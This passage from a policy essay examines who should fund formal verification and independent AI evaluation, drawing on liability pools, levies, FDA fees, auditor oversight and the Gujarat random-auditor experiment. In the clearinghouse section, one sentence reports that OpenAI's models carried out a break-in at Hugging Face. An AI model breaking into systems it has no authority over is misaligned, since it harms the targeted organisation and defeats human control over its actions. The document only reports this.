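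An AI version would have far fewer members. If five developers each promised $20 billion, the pool would cover a tenth of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It could also weaken each developer's incentive to prevent one. A developer worth $100 billion that caused a catastrophe could lose everything under ordinary liability, but would owe only $20 billion under the capped pool, the same as its blameless rivals. If the pool's members were the companies that use AI models, copying the protection for reactor designers would be a particular mistake, because the developers who could best prevent a failure would owe nothing.

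Every nuclear reactor also needs a licence, and government inspectors can shut one down, so reactor safety has never depended on liability alone. American AI developers need no such licence. If the losses from a nuclear accident exceed the industry's compensation pool, the Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims, which could leave taxpayers with most of the bill.

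## Should taxpayers or an industry levy pay?

Much of the cost of formal assurance goes into shared tools, such as proof checkers, that thousands of companies can use but no single company has enough reason to fund. Liability can make a company pay for faults in its own product, but no court will hold anyone responsible for failing to write a better proof checker. A government could pay for these tools from taxes or through a levy, which is a compulsory charge on an industry to fund a shared service. Fees can also pay the people who check a company's claims, so that the company no longer chooses and pays its own examiner.

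### Shared costs and product costs

Suppose a mathematical model of a common processor costs $5 million to build and would save each of 1,000 companies $50,000 on its own proofs. No company would pay for it alone. If one of them built it and sold licences for $20,000, another, smaller company that expected to save only $10,000 wouldn't buy one, even though letting it use the model would cost nothing. The model would therefore do the most good if it were free, but a company that gave it away couldn't recover the $5 million.

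Proof languages, proof checkers, reusable specifications and verified open-source libraries are public goods for the same reason. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that the maintainers of open-source programs such as OpenSSL would bear most of the cost of a proof.

Tools and experience from one project, such as seL4, can make the next proof cheaper. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) estimated that engineers could verify similar code for about $200 a line instead of $362, saving about $1.4 million on another kernel of the same size. Some of the authors worked for General Dynamics, which was selling systems built on such kernels, so they had a reason to be optimistic about the price.

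Companies sometimes produce shared resources without public money. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published a machine-readable description of them in 2017. Arm benefits when engineers can prove properties of software that runs on its chips, so public funding for the description might only have saved the company the expense.

Other costs are specific to one product. A proof that the drug pump's motor code keeps doses within the limit is of little use to makers of other pumps.

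### What a subsidy for one product buys

A government could still subsidize the pump's proof, which costs $0.9 million and prevents $1.6 million of expected loss. A maker that bears the whole loss would buy the proof anyway, so a subsidy would only add to its profits. A maker that bears a quarter of the loss would save $0.4 million, so it would need a subsidy of slightly more than $0.5 million to make the proof worth buying.

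Officials can't easily tell which makers would have bought the proof without help. Suppose ten apply, and six of them would have. Paying all ten $0.5 million each costs taxpayers $5 million, of which $3 million goes to those six. The subsidy produces only four extra proofs, so taxpayers spend $1.25 million on each, more than a proof costs.

That $3 million isn't lost to society, but the taxes that raise it discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy another 30 cents, the subsidy costs society $1.5 million, while the four extra proofs bring a net gain of $2.8 million. With only two extra proofs, the gain would be $1.4 million and the subsidy would do slightly more harm than good. The subsidy would also give makers a reason to choose whichever qualifying property was cheapest to prove.

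### Who funds the shared tools now?

Britain's research agency ARIA budgeted £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The programme's director, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million, about 30 percent of the budget, from fine-tuning AI models to building tools because AI was improving faster than expected. Companies were already spending heavily on better models, so public money probably does more good in tools that they can all use.

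Teams that build the tools normally have to publish them under open-source or similar licences, but teams that apply them to particular systems may keep some of their work proprietary. Taxpayers therefore also pay some product costs. Ammann argues that commercial use can spread the verified products and attract further investment. The programme hasn't decided who will maintain the tools after it ends.

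In the United States, much of the public money has come from DARPA, the defence research agency. From 2012 to 2017, its HACMS project paid engineers to rebuild vehicle software using formal methods. DARPA also paid hackers to attack the software. They could take over a small quadcopter before the rebuild but not after it, even with the source code and six weeks to try. According to Ammann, verified components later held up under sustained attack in a manned helicopter. Potts and colleagues describe a DARPA-funded project that built on seL4 to make secure software for a military drone.

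Later DARPA programmes have tried to make these methods usable by more people. CASE helped engineers design security into larger systems, and PROVERS aims to let engineers without specialist training keep proofs up to date as they change the code. The military has a strong reason to pay, since it bears the loss if an enemy takes over its drones. But it also chooses which problems to fund, and it is unlikely to choose hospital software.

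Charities have supported the development of Lean since 2023 through a dedicated non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation alone will commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI risks, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, although formal verification is only one possible use for the money. The foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI, so one developer is indirectly funding these grants. Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries, offers free verification to open-source projects. A young company gains publicity and experience from such work, but it may withdraw the offer when money is short.

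Public funding can stop too. In 2021, Australia's national science agency ended its support for the research group that had verified seL4, and the group had to find other sponsors.

Funders also risk paying for software that nobody adopts. Researchers worked for ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet traffic, but few organisations use it. Programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore advises funders to plan how people will adopt the verified code before paying for the proof.

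### What a larger programme might cost

The same article suggests verifying five widely used programs, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib, which together have about 560,000 lines. If the effort grows with the square of each program's size, as the article assumes based on the seL4 data, verifying all five by hand would take about 14,900 person-years. The article forecast that AI would make the work 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. At the 20- to 40-fold speedup that one project reported in 2026, the work would take between 370 and 750 person-years and cost roughly $110 million to $220 million, at $300,000 per person-year.

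That estimate is probably too high, because engineers can verify a large program in parts. It is also for full proofs of correctness, which cost far more than proofs that a program never makes certain memory errors.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a different way to prevent memory errors in its 2025 plan, *The Great Refactor*. The plan would spend about $100 million using AI to translate 100 million lines of old code into Rust, a language that prevents most such errors. At about $1 a line this would be very cheap, but a Rust program can still behave incorrectly.

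*AI Security Priorities* also calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could gain from its recommendations.

The largest recent American proposals would fund tests of AI models, not proofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* (2026) would have federally funded research centres test whether new models have dangerous hacking abilities. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the later budget works out to between about $0.7 million and $3.3 million per evaluation. The centres take no money from developers and have no commercial reason to please them, but they depend on the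 government agencies that sponsor them.

### Could a levy pay for the tools?

A levy of 0.05 percent on an industry with $100 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, about twice what Safeguarded AI spends in an average year. Every company in the industry would have to pay. But banks and hospitals that used the verified libraries would benefit without contributing if the levy covered only AI developers.

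The companies that pay a levy must also believe it is worth the money. British potato and vegetable growers used to pay a compulsory levy for shared research and marketing. In 2021, most of those who voted wanted to end it, and the government did so.

### Faster drug reviews

American drug makers have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of new drugs since 1992, and in return the FDA agreed to review deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year, and fees now pay for roughly two thirds of the review programme.

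The US Government Accountability Office reported that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that review speed depended more on the number of reviewers than on whether fees or taxes paid them. Taxes could therefore probably have sped up reviews about as much, if Congress had been willing to spend the money.

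The evidence on safety is mixed. The Accountability Office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent in the eight years after. Carpenter and others reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though FDA staff disputed their data. Economists led by Tomas Philipson estimated that faster access had saved at least 140,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs had taken at most 56,000.

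The terms of industry fees could lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry every five years, before Congress renews the law that authorizes the fees. Drug makers therefore help decide how quickly reviewers must work, though they don't choose who reviews their drugs.

### Who pays to watch the auditors?

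After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget.

The fee pays for the overseer, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, which suggests the oversight does some good.

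The board has been slow. In 2003 it adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and some were still in force twenty years later. Steady funding didn't prevent capture either. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a case that involved secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had obtained the lists through former board employees it had hired.

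### The clearinghouse plan

AI developers mostly choose and pay their own evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though it said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens that METR, a non-profit evaluator, used to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Respondents to a US government consultation worried that companies could capture the auditors they hire (NTIA, 2024, *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem*), though neither the Accenture nor the METR arrangement shows that an evaluator held anything back.

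The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a non-profit intermediary between developers and auditors. A developer that wanted an audit would pay a fee into a common fund, with larger developers paying more. The clearinghouse would assign an accredited auditor by lottery or rotation and pay it a set amount. Its staff would have no say in the choice, so neither developers nor auditors could lobby them for a favourable match. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would approve the standards and fees.

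The United States came close to adopting a similar system for credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued complex securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to study having a board assign the agencies instead. After the study, the SEC decided not to create the board.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the government would need to spend about $180 million over three years to start the clearinghouse. About $100 million of that would come in the first year, half of it as an advance that later fees would repay.

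Voluntary fees could make the scheme fragile. Suppose it costs $40 million a year to run and 20 developers join, so each pays an average of $2 million on top of its audits. If ten leave, the rest must pay an average of $4 million each, and more may drop out. Developers that expect a bad result have the most reason to stay away, as some New York employers do with bias audits. The plan would therefore require an audit for companies that want certain government business. Under the plan, Congress should also expect to keep paying until the fees prove sufficient.

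Other plans would leave more to the market. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours licensed verifiers that compete for business. Developers would opt in to gain a trusted mark and "legal clarity". California lawmakers passed a bill in 2026 to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Competition can lower prices and encourage better methods, but developers that choose their own verifier can look for a lenient one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, run by an independent administrator partly to avoid the competition-law problems that can arise when rivals pool their money.

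### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for separating auditors from the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Heavily polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

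Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, but taking and testing the required samples at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system for two years. They gave each of these factories a randomly chosen auditor and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

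| Readings of airborne particles under the old system | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution in the factories under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from hiring better auditors.

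About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think these factories cut the most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

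The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. The threat of punishment probably mattered too, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

The new system was cheap, adding an estimated $600 per factory a year. Auditors received about $420 more than the average price that factories under the old system reported paying, and the checks added another $180, assuming that repeating a reading costs as much as taking it the first time. The experiment is strong evidence for taking the choice and payment of auditors away from factories, but it doesn't show that an industry would accept a levy to pay for this, because research funds paid for the central pool.

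### From audits to proofs

A proof checker gives the same result whoever pays to run it, but a person reviewing the specification may be slow to point out that the theorem is trivial if they hope for more work from the developer. A clearinghouse for proofs could run the checker itself, assign a reviewer at random for a fixed fee, and publish the theorem and its assumptions in plain language. A week's review at $150 an hour would cost $6,000, and reviewing one in five specifications a second time would add an average of $1,200 per specification.

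In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the pollution again to see whether the auditor had told the truth. No measurement can settle a disagreement between reviewers about whether a specification is complete, so the clearinghouse could plant faults in specifications, such as deleting the pump's rule about air in the line, and pay more to the reviewers who found them.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified people. If only three reviewers understand both drug pumps and formal proofs, a pump maker will soon know them all. An honest review would change little unless a customer, insurer or regulator acted on it. In Gujarat, for example, honest audits worked alongside a regulator that punished polluters.

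### Six costs and four payers

The table gives the best argument for each possible payer of each cost, and the best objection.

| Cost | Developer | Customer | Industry levy | Taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | **For:** It knows the product best. **Against:** It may choose a property that is easy to prove. | **For:** A hospital knows which errors it fears most. **Against:** Few customers have the skill to write one. | **For:** One specification can serve many companies. **Against:** The largest companies may shape it to suit their own products. | **For:** Rules on fairness and privacy need public authority. **Against:** Officials know less about each product. |
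| Modelling the environment | **For:** It can test its own motors and sensors. **Against:** Rivals could use a general model without paying. | **For:** It knows how its staff use the product. **Against:** It sees only its own wards or offices. | **For:** Many companies need the same processor model. **Against:** Users in other industries would pay nothing. | **For:** Extra users of an open model cost nothing. **Against:** Funding may end while proofs still depend on the model. |
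| Finding the proof | **For:** It can redesign the product to make the proof easier. **Against:** It may refuse if other people bear the loss. | **For:** A large buyer can demand a proof before it signs. **Against:** Small buyers will wait for each other to pay. | **For:** It can cover libraries that the whole industry uses. **Against:** Companies that use a library very little still have to pay. | **For:** It can cover open-source code whose maintainers have no money. **Against:** It may pay for proofs that companies would have bought anyway. |
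| Checking the proof | **For:** Running the checker costs it very little. **Against:** A reviewer it pays may overlook a trivial theorem. | **For:** It can run the checker without trusting the seller. **Against:** It may not understand what the theorem covers. | **For:** Pooled fees can pay a reviewer whom the developer didn't choose. **Against:** If joining is voluntary, developers with bad results will stay out. | **For:** A public reviewer doesn't need the developer's business. **Against:** Reviews may be slow or open to political pressure. |
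| Performance given up | **For:** It can look for a design that loses less. **Against:** Rivals that skip the proof can sell a faster product. | **For:** It can decide whether safety is worth a slower product. **Against:** People outside the sale may bear the harm. | **For:** It can compensate companies that accept a slower product. **Against:** They have a reason to exaggerate what they lost. | **For:** Everyone can share the cost of protecting privacy in public statistics. **Against:** Small places lose the most accuracy. |
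| Repeating the work after each change | **For:** It decides how often the product changes. **Against:** It may delay an update to avoid paying for a new proof. | **For:** A maintenance contract can provide steady funding. **Against:** A customer who can't easily switch may have to overpay. | **For:** A yearly fee suits a yearly cost. **Against:** Companies may vote to end it, as British growers did. | **For:** It can maintain shared code that no company owns. **Against:** Research grants usually last only a few years. |
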